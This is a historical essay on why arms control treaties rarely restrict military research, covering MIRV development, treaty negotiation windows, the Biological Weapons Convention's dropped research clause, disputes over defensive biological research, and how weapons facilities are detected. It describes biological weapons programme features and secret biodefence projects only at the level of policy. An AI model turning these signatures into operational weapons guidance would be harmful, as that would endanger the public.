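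A government can also pay for research without fully controlling it, because a minister who sets a goal may be unable to judge which experiments serve it. *Nuclear strategy and the development of military technology* (2010), a Norwegian study of the American submarine missile programme, notes that nuclear weapons require technical expertise that tends to limit civilian supervision.

### The origins of multiple-warhead missiles

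Much of this dispute concerns the multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle, or MIRV. A missile with MIRVs carries several warheads on a small manoeuvring platform called the bus. After the main rockets burn out, the bus changes its speed and direction and releases the warheads one at a time, each towards its own target. An older system scattered its warheads around a single target. The United States deployed MIRVs on its Minuteman III missiles in 1970 and on its Poseidon submarine missiles in 1971. The Soviet Union followed in the mid-1970s.

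Herbert York, a physicist who had directed the Livermore weapons laboratory and then the Pentagon's research, thought the development of MIRVs had been almost impossible to stop. He traced the MIRV bus partly to Transtage, a rocket stage for placing several satellites in different orbits, which was not built to meet a weapons requirement. Engineers on separate programmes exchanged ideas and sometimes changed jobs. York concluded that a government could have cut many of these links and MIRVs would still have appeared on missiles at the start of the 1970s. The summary of his report in SIPRI's *The Origins of MIRV* (1973) says that strong and willing political leaders could generally stop a major weapon at any stage, but treats MIRVs as a special case because they were so closely tied to the rest of the arms race.

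Leitenberg's *The Origin of MIRV* (1984) treats York's account as the main example of a mistaken belief in a "technological imperative". "Technology supplies the means, not the reasons," Leitenberg wrote. He cites 1968 testimony by John Foster, the Pentagon's research director, that planners in 1961 and 1962 had found more targets than there were Minuteman missiles, and that the MIRV concept was originally a way to cover them. Transtage may have helped persuade people that MIRVs would work, but the military demand arose independently. The Soviet Union had shown a roughly similar ability when its early Venus probes separated from a vehicle in Earth orbit, but this did not lead it to build MIRVs at the time.

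Ruchonnet's *MIRV* (1976), a declassified history from Livermore, contains evidence for both accounts. In 1957, engineers at the aircraft company Convair considered putting several warheads or decoys on the Atlas missile. The next year a Pentagon committee proposed multiple warheads to exhaust a missile defence's interceptors. Demand for multiple warheads therefore predated Able-Star, a rocket stage that released several satellites in April 1960. But Ruchonnet also describes Able-Star and Transtage as direct predecessors of the bus. By 1962 engineers had restartable rockets, better gyroscopes, on-board computers and designs for small thermonuclear warheads, and several people arrived at the MIRV concept independently.

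As York said, cancelling one team's work would probably have made little difference. But the inventors were all trying to solve problems that the government had already identified, and officials disagreed about the solution. Some Air Force leaders preferred large warheads and feared that MIRVs would weaken their case for more missiles. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, had capped the number of missiles and liked MIRVs because they would weaken that case. He and his research director agreed to fund them in the spring of 1965. The development of MIRVs therefore depended on McNamara winning this argument and was not automatic.

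Official statements are an unreliable guide to what the government wanted. In *Why MIRV?*, Krepon counts five main public arguments for MIRVs and finds that advocates changed their arguments over time. Foster explained that MIRVs had begun as a way to hit more targets, then a year later called them "our hedge" against Soviet missile defences. Ruchonnet thought either purpose would probably have been enough by itself.

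Morgan (2000), in *Factors promoting weapons research in cold war America*, attributes MIRVs mainly to scientists' drive to innovate. She criticises Ted Greenwood, whose book on the MIRV decision found that technology, bureaucracy and political leadership had all played a part. But she also explains that the Cold War gave scientists abundant resources. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, President Dwight Eisenhower recommended a fivefold increase in the National Science Foundation's funding for science education and created new agencies and posts for military research. Those were political decisions, so her evidence also supports Leitenberg's argument.

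Potter (1977) finds the main theoretical objection to MIRVs in a report from as early as 1962. If each missile carries one warhead, an attacker has to use at least one missile for every enemy missile it destroys. With several warheads on each missile, the attacker can destroy more missiles than it uses, so both sides have more reason to strike first in a crisis.

The arithmetic is simple. If one warhead has a probability p of destroying a missile silo, and n warheads attack it independently, the chance that the silo is destroyed is

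P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Leitenberg cites a calculation that a 50-kiloton warhead would have about a 0.62 chance of destroying a silo of moderate strength if the typical miss were about an eighth of a mile. Three warheads would raise the chance to 0.95. A missile with ten warheads could then send three at each of three silos and destroy 2.8 of them on average.

The MIRV case therefore supports only part of the claim about prediction. In 1958 nobody could reasonably have banned a satellite launcher to prevent MIRVs. By 1962, eight years before deployment, specialists understood both the weapon and its likely effect. A treaty then could have banned flight tests of the bus without restricting research on rockets or computers.

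### Describing a weapon that does not exist

Even a weapon that specialists can foresee may be difficult to describe in a treaty. An arms control expert quoted by Leitenberg argued that verification rules must be "easily described in treaty terms" so that governments can act on them. The expert saw no general way to control military research, because inspectors would sometimes have to deal with the thoughts and intentions of individual scientists. Nuclear explosions were an exception, because a single experiment was large enough for outsiders to recognise.

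Negotiators can sometimes avoid this problem by defining a weapon by what it does and leaving its technology open. In 1971 the United States proposed a ban on deploying missile defences that used new, "exotic" technologies. Soviet negotiators replied that a treaty should not cover undefined systems, many of which did not yet exist even on paper. The two sides partly settled the issue the following year with Agreed Statement D of the ABM Treaty, which later became central to the dispute over the Strategic Defense Initiative. A treaty can cover weapons that nobody has invented, but a broad description makes later disagreement about what it includes more likely.

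States find it easier to ban a future weapon when research has shown that they do not want it. In 1964 an American study concluded that missiles on the ocean floor were impractical, and the two superpowers later agreed to keep nuclear weapons off the seabed. Without the study, a cautious government might have wanted to keep the option open. Leitenberg thinks the treaties on Antarctica and outer space were possible for a similar reason, since neither superpower had a major weapon it considered worth deploying there.

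Governments have had trouble agreeing on how to describe even existing military research. Leitenberg, in *Studies on Military R&D and Weapons Development*, recalls that Sweden proposed a United Nations report on the subject in 1983. The Soviet member of the expert group insisted on removing information about the Soviet Union, although all of it was already public. The American member rejected the cuts. The group required unanimity, so the United Nations never released the report.

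### Research as insurance against surprise

Fear of surprise led even opponents of a weapon to support research on it. For nearly fifteen years, independent scientists advised the US government against deploying a series of missile defences. Each time, they also recommended more research, so that a rival could not surprise the country with something new. That research then produced the next system. Nike-Zeus gave way to Sentinel and then Safeguard, and the next design, Hardsite, was meant to answer the objections to Safeguard.

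A government's own discoveries can make it fear that a rival could make the same ones. In 1961 American planners knew so little about Soviet missile defences that they modelled them on the American Nike-Zeus system. Later, American laboratories built nuclear devices that gave off new mixtures of radiation. According to Ruchonnet, planners assumed that the Soviet Union could build similar devices and use them against incoming warheads. Engineers redesigned the American warheads to survive such an attack, which repeatedly delayed the MIRV programme.

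The fear had some basis, because forecasts of Soviet progress were often wrong. American analysts expected the first Soviet missile with MIRVs in 1971, and it arrived three or four years later. They then underestimated how quickly the Soviet Union would make its new missiles more accurate. A government that has made such errors has good reason to keep some research going, though the errors do not show how much research it needs.

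In 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, asked for research in return for supporting that year's partial ban on nuclear tests. They set four conditions, known as safeguards:

- an aggressive, continuing programme of underground nuclear tests
- modern nuclear laboratories, with theoretical and exploratory work that would attract and retain scientists
- facilities for quickly resuming tests in the atmosphere if national security required it or the Soviet Union broke the treaty
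- better monitoring of the treaty and of Soviet and Chinese nuclear activities

The condition about laboratories concerned people as much as buildings. A country can keep a test site in reserve, but skilled scientists may leave if they have little to do, and training replacements takes years.

The chiefs recognised that a complete test ban could have preserved an American lead, but they preferred that both countries keep testing, and they expected the United States to stay ahead. Leitenberg objects that the Soviet Union eroded the American lead every time it had a few more years to work. If he is right, a country that is ahead may lose more than it gains by leaving research unrestricted.

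In 1972 Pentagon leaders made similar demands after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). On 26 May the United States and the Soviet Union signed the ABM Treaty and an interim agreement on offensive missiles. Within a week, Defense Secretary Melvin Laird and John Foster asked Congress for new or accelerated programmes. Foster listed eight, including the Trident submarine, the B-1 bomber, cruise missiles for submarines, a defence for missile silos and better means of verification. Laird left out three of Foster's programmes but added improved re-entry vehicles. Laird and Admiral Thomas Moorer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said they could not support the agreements unless Congress approved the programmes.

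Foster described the requests as a hedge in case the agreements expired or the Soviet Union abandoned them, but a new bomber and a new class of submarine go well beyond research. The Pentagon's reasoning was also inconsistent. It later defended missile defence research partly as insurance against a sudden end to the ABM Treaty, while the official in charge of its five-year budget projections assumed the treaty would last. The Soviet Union acted similarly, approving advanced development or deployment of new missiles, submarines and aircraft carriers during the relatively friendly mid-1970s.

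James Schlesinger, a later defence secretary, gave a better argument for hedging in March 1974. Krepon quotes him telling senators that research on MIRVs prepared the United States for a Soviet breach of the ABM Treaty. If Soviet leaders knew that American warheads could get through a missile defence, they would have less reason to build an illegal one. Such research can make a treaty more stable. But MIRVs were well past the research stage by then, as the United States had been deploying them for almost four years. The physicist Richard Garwin recalled that the government did not seriously consider giving them up after the ABM Treaty had removed the threat they were meant to counter.

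The safeguards may still have been worthwhile. Open opposition from the Joint Chiefs could have endangered the 1963 treaty in the Senate, and the treaty ended American and Soviet tests in the atmosphere.

### When agreement is possible

If governments insist on keeping their research, negotiators have to find a later point to act. In a 1981 study that Leitenberg quotes at length, Makins looked for that point in the histories of MIRVs, missile defences, cruise missiles, chemical weapons and arms limits in Europe. The study identified three factors that affect the chance of an agreement.

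A technology with many uses is harder to restrict. A narrow ban may leave a way round it, while a broad one may stop work that a government wants to continue. Cruise missiles had this problem because they fell between strategic and battlefield weapons. According to Huisken's study of the second round of SALT talks, they were among the most contentious issues, largely because of this ambiguity.

Technological momentum also matters. A programme that is advancing quickly and is nearly finished is hard to stop, whereas one with technical or budget problems is a better candidate for a treaty.

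The third factor is asymmetry. A state is unlikely to accept a ban that would leave its rival close to having a weapon and itself far behind. In May 1978 the Soviet Union proposed a ban on all new intercontinental missiles for the length of the planned treaty. The United States refused because it increasingly wanted the MX, a large missile then in development. When the MX fell behind schedule, the Americans proposed a ban on deploying new missiles. The Soviet Union, whose own next missile was apparently closer to deployment, refused.

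Makins concluded that these factors usually create two "time windows" for agreement.

| | Early window | Late window |
|---|---|---|
| Opens | When development has shown what the weapon can do and why it matters | When both sides have mastered the technology |
| Closes | When one side is ready to produce and deploy the weapon and the other is not | When full deployment is complete |
| Most likely agreement | A ban or a strict limit | Fairly generous limits on numbers |

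The early window for limiting missile defences stayed open for years because the technology worked poorly, and the window for cruise missiles stayed open because the armed forces had little interest in them. The United States proposed a ban on intercontinental cruise missiles in 1970, but the Soviet Union dismissed the weapons as obsolete. Soviet interest revived only when the American programme became serious. A weapon that nobody wants may be easy to ban, but governments may also see little reason to ban it.

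Negotiators had very little time to limit MIRVs before deployment. Leitenberg notes that negotiating limits on one major weapon could take three to six years, and the MIRV programme went from funding to deployment in five. Gerard Smith later described the two sides' proposals in the SALT talks. The American proposal would have banned deployment but let the United States keep producing and stockpiling MIRVs, which it had already tested. The Soviet proposal would have banned production and deployment but let the Soviet Union continue testing, and nobody could have verified the production ban. Smith wrote that cynics might suspect the two governments of cooperating to keep a weapon that both wanted.

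Makins's scheme helps explain why treaties seldom restrict research. Neither side can judge what it would be giving up until a good deal of research and some development have been done. By the time both can judge, one of them may be too close to success to stop. The scheme is more useful to historians than to negotiators because it is much easier to date a window for agreement afterwards than to know how long it will stay open.

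### Attempts to restrain military research

Several scientists looked for restraints that did not depend on predicting the next weapon. In 1971 York proposed a complete nuclear test ban and a limit on the rate of missile launches. Engineers need flight tests to measure accuracy and reliability, so a launch limit would slow many kinds of improvement. York also wanted to ban certain missile improvements, restrict research, development and testing in antisubmarine warfare, and gradually reduce the number of people and facilities devoted to military research.

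Harvey Brooks repeated York's suggestions in 1975 and added three. International observers would watch the areas where test missiles landed. Governments would reorganise research to reduce the pressure to deploy whatever it produced. Scientists around the world would refuse to do military work.

York's limits on nuclear tests and missile launches applied to events that outsiders could detect. Cuts to research staff would have been harder to verify, since the Soviet Union paid for most of its military research out of its general science budget. A worldwide refusal by scientists never came close, though the mathematician Norbert Wiener publicly refused to do further military research and some wartime nuclear scientists also left weapons work. Scientists had more success with a petition against the use of herbicides in Vietnam, which more than 5,000 of them had signed by February 1967. Together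 with diplomatic pressure, it helped to end the spraying, but it was a protest against using a weapon, not against research.

Zuckerman believed that laboratories drove the arms race. In a 1983 speech in Stockholm, he said that the best way to end it was to stop funding military laboratories, especially those that designed nuclear weapons. Scientists had ridiculed the writer Lewis Mumford for suggesting something similar in the 1950s. In Leitenberg's view, a funding moratorium would last only as long as political leaders did not want new weapons. It would also require each government to trust the other's accounts, and the Soviet accounts did not show where the money went.

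Legislatures can cut military research without a treaty, but in the United States, Congress usually did so because a programme was too expensive or did not work. In a rare exception between 1973 and 1975, Senator Thomas McIntyre got Congress to remove money for making submarine missiles more accurate. He argued that the government itself had denied seeking such improvements. By mid-1975, the Navy was nevertheless pursuing a wide range of projects to improve the missiles' accuracy.

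Congress also tried to make officials predict the effects of new weapons. A law from the mid-1970s required an Arms Control Impact Statement with each funding request for a nuclear weapons programme, including research. The law also covered other military programmes that would cost more than $250 million in total or $50 million in a year. Four of the six agencies concerned asked President Gerald Ford to veto it, but he signed it.

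The first statements arrived in August 1976. By law, about 70 programmes needed one, but the administration submitted only 16. Most were no longer than a paragraph, and they mainly discussed the programmes' benefits. They also came after Congress had authorised the defence budget, just before the final vote on the money. The chairmen of the two responsible committees wrote that they were "frankly appalled". Congress could have delayed the vote but did not. Its committees published seven model statements to show what they expected.

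The statements became longer and more competent under President Jimmy Carter, but they still justified decisions that the administration had already made. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which helped to prepare them, could not publicly attack the Defense Department's programmes. Leitenberg found no effect from the statements on military research. He thought that Congress learned more from its own Office of Technology Assessment, which did not answer to the president. The impact statements are poor evidence that nobody can foresee what a weapon will do, because the agencies that wrote them had little freedom to report bad news.

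## Dual use and the question of intent

Scientists who study a dangerous disease may intend to prevent it or to spread it, and much of the early work is the same in both cases. The negotiators of the Biological Weapons Convention first included a clause on research and then dropped it, so biology is a good test of how far dual use explains why treaties rarely restrict research.

### How the research clause disappeared

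Britain submitted a working paper on microbiological warfare in Geneva on 6 August 1968, which SIPRI's *CB Disarmament Negotiations, 1920-1970* (1971) reprints in full. Britain wanted to ban "research work aimed at production" of the prohibited agents and equipment. Under its proposal, civil medical or health authorities would also have had access to any research that might lead to accusations. International investigators could have examined this research if necessary, and the public could have scrutinised it as far as national security and commercial secrecy allowed.

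The draft convention that Britain submitted on 10 July 1969 kept the ban but dropped these rules on access. In Article II, reproduced in CBW Events' *July 2019 selections* (2019), each party promised "not to conduct, assist or permit research aimed at production" of the banned items. A state that suspected a breach could complain to the UN Security Council and request an investigation. The words "aimed at" made the ban depend on the purpose of the research, but the draft did not specify how to establish that purpose. Britain said that countries could still prepare passive defences, but according to SIPRI, it did not make clear whether they could develop new warfare agents to do so.

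The clause survived more than a year of revision. In 1970 the United States proposed extending it to toxins, poisons made by living things, and Britain agreed. Then, on 30 March 1971, the Soviet Union and its allies gave up their demand for a single treaty on chemical and biological weapons and submitted a biological draft of their own. It followed the British text in most respects but left out research. Britain said it regretted the omission. The joint American and Soviet draft of August 1971 also left research out, as did the final text, which the UN General Assembly approved that December by 110 votes to none, according to Tuzmukhamedov.

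The Soviet draft also added development, which the British draft had left out of its ban on production, acquisition and research. The Soviet version, in the Office of the Historian's *Draft Convention Submitted to the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament* (1971), began with a promise "not to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire" the banned items. Research aimed at production could reasonably count as development, so dropping research may have narrowed the ban less than it seems to. But as Leitenberg points out in *The Question of Offensive/Defensive Distinctions in Biological Weapons Related Research* (2004), diplomats have never agreed on a precise boundary between research and development.

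SIPRI gives no reason for the removal of research, though it records why the Soviet bloc left out another British clause, a ban on using biological weapons. Verification cannot be the whole explanation, since the convention also bans production, which governments did not expect to verify either. The British minister George Thomson told Parliament, in Hansard's *Geneva Disarmament Committee Draft Treaty* (1969), that inspections would be too intrusive for many states and would still not rule out secret production. Soviet-bloc diplomats said international control would require an inspector in every pharmacy and garage. France refused to sign a treaty without international control, but most governments were willing to do without it. SIPRI concluded that they had put the problem aside once they decided to give up biological weapons, and that what mattered was how useful the military thought the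 weapons were.

Governments may have kept research because they still valued it. A draft American decision from November 1969, the *National Security Decision Memo* (1969), proposed supporting international efforts to limit biological warfare programmes "to defensive research and development only". The British clause would not necessarily have banned such work, but it would have given rivals grounds for complaint. Britain also seems not to have made the clause a priority. In Hansard (1971), the minister Joseph Godber said that Britain's main effort that year had been to get the treaty to cover the use of biological weapons, and he did not mention research among the main differences between the British draft and the final text.

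### A ban defined by purpose

The convention relies on a general purpose criterion, which bans things according to their purpose, not by a fixed list. The first paragraph of Article I covers biological agents and toxins if their type or amount has "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The second covers "weapons, equipment or means of delivery designed to use such agents" for hostile purposes or in armed conflict.

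Under the general purpose criterion, a hospital can keep a culture that an army may not put into a shell, and the ban extends to agents that nobody had thought of in 1971. A list of banned organisms would have been easier to apply, but doctors and vets need many of the organisms that could go on it, and it would have gone out of date as biologists discovered or made new ones.

Negotiators argued over which purposes to allow. In 1970 the Netherlands suggested permitting only agents "exclusively required for prophylactic or protective purposes", because states might interpret "peaceful" differently. Britain replied that this would exclude legitimate peaceful uses. The joint draft of August 1971 mentioned "prophylactic or other peaceful purposes", and negotiators added "protective" by the end of September. This made defence against biological attack an explicitly permitted purpose, and most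 later disputes have been about defence.

SIPRI warned in 1971 that the rule would allow some production to continue, which would lead to marginal violations and accusations of violations. It thought less secrecy around biological research would reduce the danger. Article I refers to quantities but sets no figures. An inspector who found a stock of some organism would have to work out how much a vaccine programme needed and whether the programme was genuine. Quantity helps even less in judging research, since many experiments need very little material.

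### Basic and applied research

Leitenberg asked how well an outsider could sort research into permitted and suspicious kinds. He wrote a paper on the question at SIPRI for a 1970 microbiology congress in Mexico City, and returned to it in *Research and Development in (C)BW* (1984). He examined three pairs of labels: basic and applied, civil and military, and offensive and defensive.

A treaty could exempt basic research if outsiders could recognise it. In 1968 critics in Britain objected to the government's microbiological laboratory at Porton funding university research. Ernst Chain, who had shared a Nobel Prize for his work on penicillin, replied that the grants supported fundamental studies with little or no relation to biological warfare, and that the scientists could publish their results. Leitenberg agreed that the studies were fundamental and scientifically sound, but argued that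 research on chemical and biological warfare consists of exactly such studies, because doctors and weapons designers both need to know how poisons affect the body. The freedom to publish did not show that the work was unrelated to weapons, since a military programme can use published results.

The agencies that paid for such research were often more open about its military value than the scientists were. Under its guidelines, the Pentagon could fund research at foreign institutions only if the work was "clearly significant in meeting urgent defense needs" and could not wait. The US Navy's research office described its work as "mission oriented" and had staff in several American cities and London who followed research sponsored by other agencies. The same experiment can therefore be basic research for a scientist with no application in mind and applied research for the agency that funds it.

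### Civil and military research

Leitenberg's main examples of how hard it is to separate civil from military research come from physics. In 1949 the American authorities in occupied Germany prohibited fundamental research "wholly or primarily of a military nature". Samuel Allison, the wartime director of the Chicago laboratory that worked on the atomic bomb, wrote the next year that a conscientious military governor would struggle to apply the rule. He doubted that a board of scientific advisers could help much. John von Neumann, a mathematician who advised the US government on weapons, wrote that "it is never possible to separate the lions from the lambs". He thought attempts to keep secret military science apart from open science worked for perhaps five years.

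The physicist Rudolf Peierls, by contrast, said that during the Second World War it had been relatively easy to guess the direction of Germany's secret atomic research from what German scientists published openly, and that the guesses had turned out to be correct.

Leitenberg suggests that Peierls could do this because he already assumed a purpose, whereas Allison and von Neumann were writing about research in general. A 1964 study for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency supports this explanation. It found that a country's open scientific literature was the richest source of early signs of a new weapon, but that analysts could recognize them only if they had already imagined the weapon. Peierls's success is therefore a poor guide to peacetime. He knew Germany was an enemy and only had to work out what it was doing, while a treaty inspector would also have to find out whether a country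 had hostile plans.

To deal with this problem, Yugoslavia proposed that governments put every establishment that worked on chemical or biological weapons under civilian administration or control, and pass laws against research for weapons purposes. This might have made a secret programme harder to run, but civilian status proves little about an establishment's purpose. The Soviet Union later hid much of its biological weapons work inside what looked like a pharmaceutical organisation.

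### Offensive and defensive research

Defensive research is the hardest kind to classify because a country has to understand a weapon to protect people from it. In 1970 Leitenberg concluded that an observer could perhaps tell offensive from defensive research, but that the answer depended largely on what the observer knew or suspected about the national programme behind it, which he called the programme's "intent". He later wrote that the "circular nature of that conclusion significantly undercut its value".

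Inferring a country's intent from its research is circular. An observer examines the research to find out whether the country has a weapons programme, but the research looks the same in either case. The observer can call it offensive only by assuming that the country wants weapons, which is what the observer was trying to find out.

Probability theory makes the problem more precise. If E is the evidence from a laboratory, then

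odds of a weapons programme after seeing E = odds before × P(E if there is a weapons programme) / P(E if there is not).

If peaceful and hostile programmes are equally likely to carry out an experiment, an observer learns nothing about intent from seeing it. Suppose the experiment is twice as likely in a weapons programme. An observer who thought there was a 10 per cent chance of such a programme would raise the estimate to 18 per cent, and one who started at 80 per cent would raise it to 89 per cent. They would still disagree about as much as before. Only evidence that is much more common in weapons programmes, such as troops training to use the weapon, would bring their estimates close together, and most of that evidence comes from outside the laboratory.

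The American accusations against Cuba illustrate the problem. In May 2002 John Bolton, the under secretary of state for arms control, said Cuba had "at least a limited offensive biological warfare research and development effort". A State Department intelligence official explained that "program", unlike "effort", would have meant something much more substantial. Secretary of State Colin Powell said that Cuba had the capacity to do such research, not that it had weapons. Leitenberg objected that capacity proved nothing, since nearly every country in Europe had it too, and asked how Cuba's alleged experiments differed from American biodefence. In 2004 Bolton admitted the intelligence was "problematic" but still called Cuba a threat. The United States published no evidence for the charge, so outsiders could judge it only by how far they trusted each government.

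Richard Falk, an international lawyer, complained in 1984 that a distinction based on intent alone invited and concealed abuse. Tom Dashiell, who helped run the Pentagon's biodefence programme, replied that a better definition would be "extremely difficult - if not impossible - to develop".

### The American definition of defence

President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons on 25 November 1969. National Security Decision Memorandum 35, issued the same day, limited US biological programmes to defensive research and development, such as immunisation and safety measures. But it did "not preclude research into the offensive aspects" of biological agents if that was necessary to decide what defences the country needed.

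The officials who prepared the decision wrote in their study that even a purely defensive programme would need some offensive research, but that the two kinds of programme would differ in emphasis. A defensive programme would concentrate on basic and exploratory research, warning devices and medical treatment, while an offensive one would concentrate on mass production and on turning agents into weapons. This distinction is a reasonable way to judge a whole programme that one can see, but it is much harder to apply to a single experiment or to a foreign programme that is partly secret.

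Governments also have an interest in giving their work a harmless name. In mid-1969, while the United States still had an offensive programme, Defense Secretary Melvin Laird wanted officials to stop using the term "CBW". He said that it lumped together a programme for chemical warfare and one for "biological research", according to the Office of the Historian's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*. CBW Events' *BWC Negotiations Chronology* records that in 1952 the British cabinet secretary, Norman Brook, hoped that if ministers ever had to justify their biological warfare research, they would not "squirm and cringe in the pretence that it is all 'defensive'". In 2002 the Pentagon said that the United States had ended "all offensive biological research" in 1969, a stronger claim than the memorandum supports.

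American officials have interpreted the permission in different ways. In 1989 David Huxsoll, who commanded the army's main biodefence laboratory, told a Senate committee that the convention prohibited research to make microorganisms more dangerous or easier to spread. By 2004 the Department of Homeland Security was planning a centre that would study some of those subjects to assess threats.

### The projects revealed in 2001

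On 4 September 2001, *The New York Times* reported that the United States had carried out three secret biodefence projects. In *United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent* (2006), Enemark used the newspaper's reporting to compare each project with the wording of Article I.

From 1997 to 2000, Project Clear Vision built a copy of a Soviet bomblet, filled it with harmless substitutes for germs, and tested it. Some government lawyers considered this legal because the purpose was defensive. Other officials replied that "a bomb was a bomb was a bomb", whatever its purpose.

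Enemark agrees with the second group. The exception for protective purposes appears only in the first paragraph of Article I, which covers agents. The second paragraph bans delivery devices "designed" for hostile use, and he reads this as describing the object, not its owner's intentions. A rifle used to stir paint is still designed to fire bullets. James Leonard, who led the American negotiators, also said that the convention was never meant to allow delivery devices for defence. Otherwise, any country could have built all the components of a weapon and called them defensive.

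The opposing argument also has some support in the text. The second paragraph contains the phrase "hostile purposes", and "such agents" refers back to agents without a peaceful justification, so purpose arguably matters there too. An American law of 1990 explicitly exempts delivery systems held for protective purposes. But a national law cannot change what a country has promised other countries, and Leonard's account of the negotiations supports the stricter reading.

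The other two projects are easier to defend. Project Bacchus tested whether terrorists could use commercial equipment to build a small production plant without governments noticing. The plant made only harmless organisms, but Enemark thinks its legality was questionable at best, because the equipment could have produced a weapon. Project Jefferson aimed to reproduce a vaccine-resistant organism that Russian scientists had already described in a journal. Enemark considers this project the closest to legal, since the quantities were small and the threat was known. Susan Wright, another critic of American biodefence, argues that a country can't use a known threat to justify creating a dangerous organism when there is no evidence that anyone else has it.

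The parties to the convention agreed in 1986 to exchange information about their laboratories, and in 1991 they extended the exchange. The United States had not mentioned any of the three projects in its declarations. Enemark believes the United States would have called similar work in a hostile country a violation. In 2005 the State Department cited published studies by Chinese military scientists to support its claim that China had parts of an offensive programme, even though the new American centre planned to work on related topics.

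### How defensive research looks to a rival

The Soviet Union signed the convention in 1972 and secretly continued to develop biological weapons. Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the programme who later moved to the United States, wrote in his 1999 memoir that "we didn't believe a word of Nixon's announcement". He and his colleagues thought the Americans were only hiding their work more carefully, even though Nixon had ordered the destruction of the stockpile and about 2,200 researchers and technicians had lost their jobs.

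This is useful evidence that a real change of policy may not convince a rival while some secret research continues. It is weaker evidence that American biodefence caused the Soviet programme, because Alibek joined only in 1975 and did not witness the original decisions. The belief was also convenient for people whose careers depended on the work, and the programme had powerful advocates in the army and among scientists.

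American scientists recognised the risk of secrecy early on. After Nixon's announcement, Ivan Bennett, who chaired a panel of presidential science advisers on biological and chemical warfare, asked biologists whether the country should conduct its defensive research in secret. British diplomats saw another source of suspicion in the 1925 Geneva Protocol. The protocol bans the use of biological weapons, but some states had signed it while reserving a right to retaliate. In August 1971 Henry Hainworth, the British ambassador to the talks, warned that if this right survived, other countries might come to fear "quite innocent activities".

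Purely medical protection can also look threatening, because a country planning a biological attack needs to protect its own troops. Before the Gulf War of 1991, American officials reportedly became more worried about an Iraqi anthrax attack after finding antibodies against the disease in captured Iraqi soldiers. Other countries could draw similar conclusions about the United States, whose annual biodefence spending rose from $414 million in 2001 to $7.6 billion in 2005. *Pathogens as Weapons* (Koblentz, 2003) argues that states tend to misjudge their rivals' biological capabilities and intentions, and that secrecy makes these errors worse.

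### Whether a workable line exists

In his 1984 study, Leitenberg thought that outsiders could sort research better than most people believed, if they were willing to make assumptions about intent. In his second study, twenty years later, he was more doubtful. If any basic research may have offensive uses, the line between defensive and offensive work has to be drawn where weapons development begins. But the United States regarded some development and testing of munitions as defensive, so the line has to move again, to production, quantities and finished weapons. Even there he found no agreement on how much testing or production was too much, since a defensive programme may need small amounts of an agent to test its equipment.

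Those who want to keep the line flexible argue that a country may be too late to protect its people if it waits for proof of a threat. Koblentz reports that a new biodefence vaccine typically takes eight to ten years to develop, several times longer than a weapon. Some of the agents that Iraq and the Soviet Union had chosen also surprised American experts.

The biological weapons specialist Jonathan Tucker doubted that research on imagined threats would help much. Scientists who try to guess an enemy's next weapon tend to assume that the enemy thinks as they do, and there are too many possibilities to prepare for them all. Organisms created for this research might also escape or reach people who would misuse them. Tucker wanted the US president to renounce the creation of more dangerous organisms for threat assessment and urge other countries to do the same. Enemark suggests working on treatments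 that would work against many diseases and on faster ways to detect outbreaks.

Leonard's rule against delivery devices is the most workable of these, because an inspector can apply it to an object without knowing its owner's intent. Tucker's rule would apply at an earlier stage, but it would be harder for outsiders to check, and scientists sometimes make organisms more dangerous for medical reasons. Neither rule separates offensive from defensive research in general. To judge most laboratory work, other countries would still have to rely on what they could learn about the whole programme.

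Openness could therefore reduce suspicion even without a precise definition. In 2002 a group of non-governmental organisations proposed that countries could keep some biodefence results confidential but should disclose what kinds of work they were doing and where. The United States published its 2004 declaration online, a step towards such disclosure. But in 2001 it had rejected an inspection protocol, partly because it thought the protocol would endanger national security and confidential business information (statement quoted in Dando and Whitby, 2025). Without inspections, other countries have to trust that a declaration is complete, and the American declarations had left out all three projects revealed in 2001.

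## How laboratory work can be detected, and how it has been missed

Even without a complete declaration, other governments can learn something from the evidence research leaves outside the laboratory. Scientists need a building, equipment, supplies and salaries. They write reports and usually publish some of their results. They also talk, and occasionally one of them leaves the country with detailed knowledge of the others' work. But peaceful laboratories leave nearly all the same evidence.

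A missile silo is much easier to identify. Builders have to dig a deep shaft, pour concrete and lay roads and cables, often at dozens of evenly spaced sites. In 2021 researchers at the Middlebury Institute in California found about 120 silos under construction near Yumen, in north-western China, by searching commercial satellite photographs.

Uranium enrichment plants have become harder to find as the technology has improved. The plant built at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, during the Second World War pumped uranium gas through porous barriers in a U-shaped building about half a mile long. Centrifuges need far less space and electricity. Iran built a hall for about 3,000 of them inside a mountain at Fordow. The United States, Britain and France made the site public in September 2009. But even a small plant handles tonnes of uranium, and microscopic particles of it settle on nearby surfaces, where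 inspectors can collect them with a cloth.

A biology laboratory may take up one floor of a hospital or university, and a satellite can photograph only the roof. It is also cheap to build. Koblentz cites a 1993 estimate by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment that a simple fermentation plant for biological agents would cost $10 million, while a plant for making bomb-grade nuclear material would cost hundreds of millions. He concludes that a biological weapons programme has few features that are both unique to weapons work and easy for outsiders to detect.

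### Lists of signatures

*The Question of Offensive/Defensive Distinctions in Biological Weapons Related Research* reprints lists of signatures for biological weapons facilities that three US government agencies drew up between 1993 and 2003. The first, by the Armed Forces Medical Intelligence Center, compares about forty features of a weapons facility with those of a legitimate one. The third appears to be partly adapted from it. The table gives examples from both lists.

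| | Weapons facility | Legitimate facility |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | Military or state | Private |
| Staff | Two scientists for each technician, many trained abroad | One scientist for every six technicians, mostly trained locally |
| Air system | Keeps microbes in | Keeps contamination out |
| Supplies | Do not match the output | Match the output |
| Equipment | Fermenters of more than 500 litres, aerosol test chambers, machines for filling weapons | Fermenters of various sizes, machines for filling bottles |
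| Storage | Refrigerated bunkers | Cold rooms inside the plant |
| Transport | Railway or heavy lorries | Light lorries |

Leitenberg thought the first list distinguished quite well between a weapons facility and a commercial one, but he warned against relying on a single item. The second list includes "pathogens not endemic to area" and high security. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has such pathogens and very likely has high security too. The list also names microbiologists, veterinarians and other specialists, who work in thousands of civilian institutions.

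The lists are also less useful for telling a weapons facility from a defensive one, because a military laboratory that develops vaccines may have state funding, aerosol chambers, monkeys and an air system that keeps microbes in.

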